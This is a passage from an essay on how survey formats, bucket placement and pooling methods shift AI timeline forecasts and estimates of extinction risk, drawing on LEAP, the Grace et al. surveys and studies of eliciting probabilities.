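Each researcher gave only three points, so an analyst has to fit a curve to them before combining everyone's forecasts. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass exactly through three points. Some of the curves were far off. One researcher gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98 percent.

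Adamczewski traced the worst errors to the way the analysis measured them. It counted a five-percentage-point difference equally at 50 percent and at 99 percent, although the change in the odds is much larger at 99 percent. He tried a different measure, then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that matched every answer. Neither step changed the combined forecast much, because most of the original curves fitted reasonably well.

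How analysts combine the curves matters more, especially for early and late dates. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year, while Adamczewski took the median. If 60 of 100 researchers are certain that a milestone will be feasible by some date and the other 40 give it no chance, the mean is 60 percent but the median is 100 percent. If only 40 are certain and 60 give it no chance, the mean is 40 percent and the median is zero. Taking the median therefore makes the milestone look less likely by an early date and more likely by a late one, which narrows the forecast.

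For 2080 and 2100, many researchers gave full automation of occupations a probability near zero, and many others gave it one near 100 percent. A combined forecast of about 50 percent for such a year would reflect a disagreement between these two groups, since few individuals held that view.

Averaging the years directly would be useless because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Among researchers who named years, the mean wait for an even chance of automating all occupations was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three "never" answers among roughly 390 people would account for almost all of that mean.

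Adamczewski's largest change was to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight. His recalculation of the original method puts the occupations median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
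| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline year moves from 2047 to 2073 mainly because of the merger. The 80 percent year shows the effect of using medians. Merging the two original forecasts would have put that year between 2110 and 2843, but Adamczewski's figure is 2103.

He argued for merging because readers tend to remember one number, and he found that they usually pick the one for tasks. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. He was moderately confident that merging was an improvement but had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean.

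A merged date stops people from choosing the wording they prefer, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording. The merged date of 2073 depends on giving the two questions equal weight, and researchers who were asked only one question gave quite different dates depending on which one it was. Adamczewski's advice to report the 20 and 80 percent years instead of a single year seems sounder. He also recommends showing how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities ranging from 1 to 60 percent.

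### The panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to regularly survey AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). For one question in the first survey, respondents read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for actual progress.

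In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also do any well-defined hour-long task as well as a competent human assistant, and some household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wanted the lowest scenario to describe little or no progress.

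This complaint is essentially about the position of the scale. The slow scenario works like an open-ended bucket, because even someone who expects no progress has to choose it. Setting the scenarios so high may have raised the panelists' forecasts, as higher buckets did in the inflation experiment by Becker and colleagues.

One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post, stressing that such comments weren't official positions of the institute. The author wrote that "best matching" includes outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. According to the author, more scenarios would have made the survey longer and could have lowered the quality of the answers, and other questions covered the full range of outcomes. The author also said that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow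 scenario.

Progress since then makes the programming part of that scenario look less ambitious. By May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks lasting about three hours 80 percent of the time, and it could presumably complete considerably longer tasks half the time. But this doesn't show whether the choice of scenarios influenced people's answers. Panelists may be influenced even if they understand "best matching", since the professional economists in the inflation surveys understood their buckets and were still influenced by them.

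Bouchard also criticized how the institute reported the answers. Its launch post originally presented them as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress, but the question had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expect 80 percent of panelists to choose it if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. That person should expect an average share of about 22 percent, more than twice their probability of rapid progress.

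The author defended asking about the panel's future judgment because it let the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective resolution. According to a comment on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after further criticism, and it now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what probabilities the experts would have given if asked directly.

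In the same exchange, the author said that LEAP included tests of framing and of how it collected answers, and that the institute would share more later. The institute's published summaries of the fourth and eighth surveys contain no results from such tests. Giving a random half of the panel a lowest scenario in which AI progress nearly stops would test Bouchard's objection most directly.

### The panel's forecasts in 2026

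The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform high-performing professionals on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labour.

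The survey combined the two formats. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Then they said when they expected this, assuming it happened, and the institute reports the answers as years for fixed probabilities:

| Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Median expert's year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 |
| 50% | 2050 |
| 75% | 2065 |

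The headline year of 2050 is conditional on the event happening before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent probability. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, and interpolating gives an unconditional 50 percent year of around 2057. The conversion is rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047.

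These dates can't show whether experts have become more cautious since the 2023 survey of AI researchers. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than one for machines that can do every task. But it also requires a commercial product and the agreement of most panelists, which could make the date later. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

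Another LEAP question has answer options that more closely resemble logarithmic buckets. Panelists divide their probability among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

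For AI's impact by 2040, experts on average gave a 35 percent probability to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Because both surveys used the same scale, this change is easier to interpret than the individual figures. Splitting level 10 in two, for example, might raise the total probability experts give to its outcomes, as splitting ranges did in other experiments.

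Panelists also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success on METR's benchmark. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Experts expected the longest such task to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported the Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If task length doubled every 4.5 months, as one version of the *AI 2027* forecast assumed, it would grow from the Mythos result to eight hours in about six months.

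The panel had made a similar mistake in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

These errors don't show that the quantile format led LEAP's panelists to forecast late dates. In the survey of AI researchers, people who named years gave earlier dates than people who gave probabilities. If the same were true of the panelists, asking them for the probability of success by fixed dates would have made their forecasts for eight-hour tasks even later.

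## Surveys on the size of catastrophic risks

In forecasts of catastrophe, the probability itself may span many orders of magnitude. Someone who calls human extinction this century unlikely could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent four months estimating such risks and trying to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

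The institute also surveyed the public, and there a change in the form of the question moved the median far more than sixfold.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The first public survey asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, whose medians for AI were 0.38 and 3 percent. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an earlier survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5 percent for extinction in the next 100 years, so that figure doesn't seem peculiar to one sample.

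The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" after the examples | Reduction |
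|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530. A government weighing the cost of prevention would reach very different conclusions depending on which survey it used.

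The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50 percent in the second. People's sense of how large the AI risk was relative to the total seems to have changed little, even though the estimates themselves fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

The second form changed both the number format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The respondents had also answered once already, and some may have taken a list of very rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

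People commenting on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the "1 in X" format or the list of rare events mattered more. One expected the format to have a large effect even with few examples, because people encounter odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another thought the list mattered more and proposed a test. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.00001 percent for a newborn becoming president. The other would see "1 in X" with common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for death in a car accident. If the second group gave lower answers, the format would be the main cause.

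Neither median necessarily reflects what people really believed. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described another survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest number on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were only trying to say that, the number they gave depended on which examples the institute had listed.

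A preference for the middle of the scale can't explain the second survey's results. The geometric midpoint between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 million is about 1 in 4,500, but both medians were below the 1-in-10-million example.

The percentages aren't obviously better. A respondent who thought extinction practically impossible could have entered 0 or 1, yet the median was 5. Karger illustrated how loosely people use percentages with an answer from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As Karger recalled it, a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist, then put the chance at about 15 percent. If someone can give 15 percent as an optimistic answer, some people may enter 5 percent to mean "hardly any chance".

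### Separating the scale from the examples

Studies of more ordinary risks have varied only the response scale. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 191 young adults short descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. One group circled a number from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The other group chose from 13 options, six of which were 10 percent or lower, starting with "less than 1 in 1,000". All values above 40 percent fell into one open bucket. Slovic and Monahan then repeated the study with 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists.

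The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts of answers. They show where the average answer fell in the list of options, with the lowest option at 0 percent and the highest at 100.

| | Mean answer, steps of ten | Mean answer, small-probability scale | Position, steps of ten | Position, small-probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 44% | 12% | 44% | 40% |
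| Clinicians | 41% | 19% | 41% | 51% |

The young adults marked almost the same place on both scales, whatever numbers were printed on them. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had used the probabilities as a rating scale, in which only the order of the options mattered. The clinicians chose somewhat higher positions on the small-probability scale, so they paid some attention to the numbers, but their mean estimate still fell by more than half.

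The choice of scale barely changed the order of the patients. Each case's mean answers on the two scales correlated at 0.95 among the young adults and 0.99 among the clinicians. The clinicians also called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used. Stated probabilities can therefore be a good guide to which of two risks someone considers larger, even when they are a poor guide to the level of either risk. The stable ratio between AI and all causes in the extinction surveys fits this pattern.

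Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found the effect again in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, using summaries of real cases instead of invented patients. It persisted when clinicians estimated how many out of 100 similar patients would be violent, and when they received instruction in such judgments before making them.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) is the closest match to the extinction surveys and varied both the number format and the examples people saw. A risk ladder is a list of familiar hazards arranged by probability. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of rare hazards in formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected the size of the estimates, and seeing a ladder or other comparison risks did not weaken that effect.

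The comparison risks also tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates of more common events less. Both changes therefore probably contributed to the fall from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. But these experiments used everyday hazards, so they can't show how much of that drop of six orders of magnitude came from each change.

### Whether experts' figures would move too

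The commenter who blamed the format asked whether the experts' figures also resulted from it. People often cite AI experts' median risk estimate of a few percent as a reason to take the danger seriously. The commenter suggested that the same experts might have given a figure such as 1 in 50,000 if they had answered in odds.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format had probably affected the tournament less than the public survey, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to converting between odds and percentages. The commenter accepted both points but noted that neither showed how much smaller the effect would be. The effect in the public survey was six orders of magnitude, so an effect half that size on the logarithmic scale would still divide the experts' figures by about a thousand.

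The superforecasters' answers partly support the reply. Their median was 0.074 percent for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, for extinction through an engineered pathogen, so they didn't treat 1 percent as the lowest number available. The experts also used fractions of a percent, with a median of 0.55 percent for nuclear war.

The experts' firm opinions are weaker evidence than they seem. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side, despite incentives to share their best arguments. But a person can firmly believe that a risk is serious without having a firm number for it. The clinicians had a median of 12 years in practice, and their numbers still moved, though most of them presumably had settled ideas about which patients were dangerous.

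Experience reduced the effect in that study. The clinicians' mean fell about 60 percent as far as the young adults' mean, measured in orders of magnitude. If AI experts moved 60 percent as far as the public did, their 3 percent estimate would become roughly 1 in 90,000. This is a very rough extrapolation from judgments about patients, and it probably overstates the shift, since participants in the tournament spent months explaining their figures to each other. But even a tenfold shift would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on AI, which is a factor of eight.

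Forecasts of catastrophic risk can't be checked for accuracy in the usual way. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that forecasters get feedback slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcomes are hard to find. If an expert on extinction says 5 percent when she means 1 in 10,000, nobody will notice the error, whereas a weather forecaster who made it would soon notice.

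Asking the experts in a second format would be much easier. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute hadn't yet asked experts or superforecasters the 1-in-X question, though he said it might. Giving the 1-in-X format to a random half of a panel that had never answered the question would also avoid asking the same people twice.

### Pooling answers that differ by orders of magnitude

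Individual answers differ even more than the medians of groups. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted the forecasters in the 2022 tournament who put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. There were 5 out of 157 for extinction from any cause, 7 out of 163 for AI and 10 out of 161 for nuclear war. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.1 percent.

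Analysts usually combine such answers by taking the median, the mean or the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25. To take the geometric mean of odds, analysts average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back into a probability. For very small risks, this is almost the same as averaging the orders of magnitude of the probabilities.

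Suppose five forecasters give 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 percent, 5 percent and 30 percent. The table shows the pooled result and what happens when one of them changes her answer:

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 7.2% | 0.19% |
| Lowest answer becomes 1 in a billion | 1% | 7.2% | 0.05% |
| Lowest answer becomes zero | 1% | 7.2% | 0 |
| Highest answer becomes 60% | 1% | 13.2% | 0.24% |

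The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, and the lowest two hardly affect it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the kind of difference that the public surveys suggest people can't express reliably. The size of the extreme answers doesn't affect the median, but it could change a lot if the middle forecaster changed her answer.

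A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so anyone who pools the tournament's forecasts this way has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number. For AI, replacing the seven zeros with 1 in a million would give a pooled figure about 35 percent higher than replacing them with 1 in a billion. For nuclear war, the difference would be about 54 percent. These effects are modest compared with others in this field, because few people answered zero.

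The method of pooling matters far more when a panel has split into camps. For the project with 22 people, the mean of the two groups' figures is 12.6 percent and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8 percent. As with Cotra's anchors, the choice depends on whether the camps hold rival theories, which favours the mean, or their figures are noisy measurements of one quantity, which favours the geometric mean. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the forecasts alone.

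How much the AI experts and superforecasters converged during the tournament also depends on the scale. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. In percentage points, the gap shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6. In orders of magnitude, it shrank by only a sixth, because the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios matter most for calculating expected damage, and percentage points for a goal such as keeping the total risk below 5 percent. He also warned against reading much into the convergence, since other things were happening in AI at the time.

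### One outcome out of five

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about catastrophe in two ways in their 2023 survey. In one question, researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (the example given was human extinction). Smaller groups each answered one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

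| Question | Equal share | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 50% | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 50% | 10% | 19% |

Extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably both extremely bad, and the direct questions weren't conditional on high-level machine intelligence being built. If the group was consistent, its mean answers to the direct questions should therefore have been no higher than its mean probability for the "extremely bad" outcome. They were 5 to 10 points higher.

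A pull towards equal shares would produce a difference in this direction. Dividing the gaps in the means by the 30-point difference between the equal shares gives weights of 18 to 35 percent, well within the range from earlier experiments. But at the 24 percent weight calculated from the first direct question, even a researcher who saw no risk would answer 12 percent, and half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less. So the pull can't have been equally strong for everyone, and the higher means may come from a minority who gave answers near 50 percent.

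The last row, on extinction from losing control of AI, has the highest median and mean, even though losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. As with the causes of death in the support theory experiments, naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Different researchers answered each question, so chance could account for some of the difference.

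A more basic limitation of the five-outcome question is that it can hide large differences between beliefs about small risks. In the weighted-average model, with a weight of only 0.1 on equal shares, a researcher who believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1 in 1,000 would state 2.1 percent, and one who believes it is 1 in a million would state 2.0 percent. A median answer of 5 percent is compatible with a true belief of about 3.3 percent at a weight of 0.1, 1.3 percent at 0.2 and zero at 0.25.

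Adding outcomes would change the figure again. If the organisers had split "extremely bad" into extinction and other disasters, the combined equal share would have been 33 percent instead of 20. A researcher with a weight of 0.1 who believed in a 3 percent risk would then have stated a total of 6 percent instead of 4.7. This change is small compared with the fall in the public's answers, because a forecaster who divides 100 percent among a few outcomes has little reason to think about numbers such as 1 in 15 million.

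### Scales made for small probabilities

On an ordinary 10-centimetre line from 0 to 100 percent, a probability of 1 in 10,000 lies a hundredth of a millimetre from zero, so rare events have almost no room. A logarithmic scale gives them much more room, but it can never reach zero, so its designer has to choose the lowest probability to include.

The magnifier scale, which medical researchers developed for questions about health risks, combines a linear scale with a logarithmic one. It shows a line from 0 to 100 percent and enlarges the part below 1 percent into a logarithmic scale. People who think a risk is around 30 percent can ignore the enlarged part, while those who would otherwise round to 0 or 1 percent can choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But the enlargement may draw answers towards the bottom of the scale, as the small-probability options did in the study by Slovic and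 Monahan.

That pull can make answers more or less accurate, depending on the true probability. People tend to guess too high for lightning or botulism, so a scale that lowers their answers will usually make them more accurate. Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the correct answer was around 1 in 50,000.

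The example helped because Rodriguez could compare two similar causes of death. Extinction has no such comparison, since how often lightning kills people is almost no evidence about whether AI will. The risk ladder therefore provides only a range of numbers, with no information about where in that range the answer belongs.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been looking for better methods. Its plan, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a pattern in earlier research: people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Any survey about extinction asks people to do this, so the answers would tend to be too high.

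By September 2024, the institute had begun a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. According to the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold. The general approach is to test methods on questions with known answers, such as causes of death, and then apply the best ones to extinction. Karger also suggested intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in a given year 50 years from now, for which past data are useful but less reliable.

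If all the test events are extremely rare, any method that lowers people's answers will look accurate, including one that would turn a correct belief of 3 percent into 1 in 100,000. A fair test would mix rare events with ones that sound just as far-fetched but have a chance of several percent. A good method would have to produce higher answers for the likelier events.

Governments often avoid exact numbers by placing risks in a matrix, with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. If each band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost tenfold in likelihood and almost tenfold in impact, and so almost a hundredfold in expected harm. A risk can even be one band lower than another in likelihood or impact and still have nearly ten times its expected harm, if the first is near the top of both its bands and the second is near the bottom of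 both.

The placement of the edges can also hide a disagreement or create one. The UK's *National Risk Register* used tenfold bands for the likelihood of an event within five years, with edges at 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the tournament experts' 6 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 250 over five years, and the superforecasters' 1 percent is about 1 in 1,550. Both fall in the same band, but they would fall in different bands if the edges were at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which are just as natural. The public's 1 in 15 million becomes about 1 in 230 million over five years, about four orders of magnitude below the register's lowest edge of 1 in 20,000.

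Officials who fill in such a matrix may also choose a band by its position, as the young adults did with the patients. If so, adding two lower bands would reduce the stated likelihood of many risks about tenfold but leave their ranking much the same. The matrix would then still be fairly useful for deciding which risks to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on any of them, because that depends on the level of the risk.

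## Elicitation designs tested against each other

To reduce these distortions, a question writer can stop showing preset buckets, or keep them and try to correct the answers afterwards. Researchers have tested versions of both approaches, but almost always on ordinary scales. They have also used different standards, and a format can do well by one and badly by another. Some checked reliability, meaning whether people who do well on a format once do well on it again. Others checked calibration (for example, whether 80 percent of true values fall within people's 80 percent ranges) or accuracy, the distance between forecasts and outcomes.

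### Quantiles against bucket probabilities

Zhu and colleagues compared the two main formats by giving 1,147 people 30 forecasting questions over five surveys. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people divided 100 percent among five buckets: below 80, three buckets each 5 rubles wide, and 95 or more. In the quantile format, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

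In both the first and last surveys, each person answered two sets of six questions, one as quantiles and one as bucket probabilities. The formats were swapped in the last survey, so each person's two quantile scores came from different questions, as did their two bucket scores. The correlation between the first and last scores was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bucket probabilities. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66 percent of the variation in quantile scores from the first and last surveys, but only 17 percent of the variation in bucket scores.

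Part of this advantage comes from the scoring rules. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, good and bad forecasters got similar bucket scores when the outcome was close to what people should have expected. When it was far from that, only poor forecasters who had bet heavily on an unlikely bucket could get a perfect score. The same luck could matter on a logarithmic scale, where one open-ended bucket may cover several orders of magnitude.

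These results concern reliability, not bias. Even if the quantile format made everyone's answers ten times too high, the better forecasters could still come out ahead every time. The study also used ordinary buckets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be with tenfold ones.

The quantile format also confused some people. They entered percentiles in descending order, or typed numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if the form had asked for probabilities. An online form can catch these mistakes by rejecting any answer smaller than the one before it.

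Overconfidence is a harder problem. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, note that people's 90 percent ranges often contain the truth half the time or less. They also cite a review that found neither format clearly better calibrated. On a logarithmic scale, too narrow a range can greatly reduce the calculated mean. The forecaster in the opening example had a 90 percent range of 230 to 440,000. If she instead stated a 90 percent range half as wide in orders of magnitude, it would run from about 1,500 to 66,000 and contain the answer only 59 percent of the time. The mean would fall from 142,000 to 19,400.

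Even honest quantiles don't show how values are distributed within the tail. In that example, values above the 95th percentile contribute 74 percent of the mean, but their distribution can't be determined from her five answers. Replacing buckets with quantiles therefore avoids bucket edges chosen by the question writer, but an analyst who needs a mean still has to assume a shape for the top 5 percent.

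### Several predictions of the same number

Many people are unfamiliar with percentiles, so Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, instead asked for three predictions of the same number under different penalties. In one question, the penalty for guessing too high was three times the penalty for guessing too low. In another the two penalties were equal, and in the third the penalty for guessing too low was three times as large.

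Each penalty leads to a particular percentile. Suppose every unit of underestimation costs *a* and every unit of overestimation costs *b*. Raising a prediction by one unit saves *a* if the outcome is higher and costs *b* if it is lower. The forecaster should keep raising her prediction until these balance:

a(1 − F) = bF, so F = a/(a + b)

F is the chance that the outcome is below her prediction. She should stop at her 25th percentile when a = 1 and b = 3, and at her median when the penalties are equal.

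Eyting and Schmidt tested this on 282 people in a Frankfurt laboratory. Some made the three predictions, and others gave probabilities for four buckets of equal width. The quantities were the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen, a random number from 0 to 99, the number on a ball drawn from an urn, and the high temperature on a past day in Frankfurt. Everyone answered again after receiving either a weak or a strong clue, which made 15 comparisons.

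The bucket forecasts were consistently too narrow in eight of the 15 cases, while the predictions showed no such pattern in any. But the predictions, unlike the buckets, were systematically off-centre for the dots and, at first, for the temperature. Before the clues, the two methods were about equally accurate, except that the predictions did worse on the dots. Strong clues tended to improve the predictions' accuracy relative to the buckets'. People also answered faster with the predictions, which were slightly more consistent with their later decisions about whether to pay for the uncertain amount.

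Eyting and Schmidt suggest that the bucket edges gave people who knew little a helpful anchor. The edges could help because the researchers knew the possible range, such as 150 to 250 dots, and had divided it into equal parts. Someone asking about a quantity that spans ten orders of magnitude doesn't know where the plausible values are, so an anchor could just as easily mislead. The result is weak support for using preset buckets there.

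The penalties would also need to change. If the range runs from 1 to 10 billion and penalties are calculated on the natural scale, predicting 1,000 when the answer is 10,000 incurs less than a ten-thousandth of one percent of the maximum penalty, so forecasters would have almost no reason to think about small values. If penalties were based on orders of magnitude, the same mistake would incur a tenth of the maximum. Forecasters would still do best by reporting the same percentiles. Eyting and Schmidt didn't test this version.

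### Choosing between pairs of numbers

In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, Welsh and Begg (2018) developed a method in which people compare values instead of producing an estimate. A computer draws two values at random from a wide starting range, and the person says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are, from 50 to 100 percent. If someone is completely sure that 100 is closer than 200, the computer removes everything above 150, the midpoint. After ten pairs, the remaining values form the person's range.

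The computer calculates a best guess from the less certain choices. If someone chooses 200 over 100 with 70 percent confidence, the computer records 170, which is 70 percent of the way from 100 to 200. It then averages these values, leaving out pairs that fall outside the final range.

In the first experiment, 31 students judged how many circles were on a screen. The true number was between 100 and 300, and the starting range was 0 to 400. When students stated a minimum and maximum directly, their ranges contained the answer less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent with MOLE. The hit rate overstates MOLE's advantage, though, because its ranges were more than three times as wide. A student using MOLE who never claimed to be certain would have kept the whole starting range and scored 100 percent.

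The best guesses are more convincing evidence, because their correlation with the true number was 0.64 for MOLE and close to zero for the direct methods. The first pair of numbers also had no detectable influence on the final guess, which lessens the concern about anchoring.

Much of MOLE's benefit may come from asking repeatedly. In a second experiment, Welsh and Begg asked people for ten direct estimates of the same display, mixed in with 30 other displays. The average error was 23.5 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for MOLE, and the ranges contained the answer almost as often. The main difference was that the mixed displays took 17 minutes and MOLE took three.

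A third experiment used general knowledge questions, such as the area of Queensland. MOLE's ranges contained the answer 72 percent of the time, more often than ranges that people stated directly. But for questions without natural limits, the researchers set the starting range from zero to either two or five times the true answer, which a forecasting site can't do because it doesn't know the answer in advance.

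On a scale from 1 to 10 billion, the computer would need to draw its numbers evenly from the logarithmic scale, because 99.99 percent of numbers drawn evenly from the natural scale would be above 1 million. Asking which of two numbers is closer to the answer would also be ambiguous. An estimate of 20,000 is closer to 1,000 by subtraction but closer to 100,000 by ratio. Asking whether the answer is above or below 10,000, the geometric midpoint of 1,000 and 100,000, avoids the ambiguity.

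The starting range would still matter. Someone who had no idea and always answered "50 percent" would, on average, end up with a best guess of 100,000, the middle of the logarithmic scale. If the question writer extended the top of the range by two orders of magnitude, that guess would rise to 1 million.

### Buckets around the forecaster's own estimate

A question writer can ask each person for a best estimate and build the buckets around it, instead of using one scale for everyone. In *Expectations*, Rothschild (2012) gave each person nine buckets centred on their estimate and asked them to divide 100 chances among the buckets. If someone put more than half the chances in one bucket, the program divided that bucket into a new set. The questions covered calories, concert tickets, petrol prices, film takings and unemployment.

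People who gave narrower distributions tended to make more accurate estimates. This relationship was weaker or absent among people who instead stated their confidence in words or gave lower and upper 90 percent limits. Giving more weight to people with narrow distributions also made the group's forecast more accurate. However, Rothschild didn't compare these buckets with fixed ones, so his experiment can't show whether they reduced partition dependence or range effects.

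The distributions were also slightly too narrow. For film takings, the standard deviation of people's estimates was 55 percent of their average, but the average person's distribution had a standard deviation of only 31 percent of its mean. Disagreement between people exceeded individual uncertainty in four of the five categories, which means many people must have been overconfident.

A randomised comparison with fixed buckets comes from the Bundesbank's household survey. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2024), in *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales*, gave some households the usual ten inflation buckets, centred on zero, and others the same ten buckets centred on their own estimate. The analysis covered 3,549 people who expected inflation:

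| | Centred on zero | Centred on own estimate |
|---|---|---|
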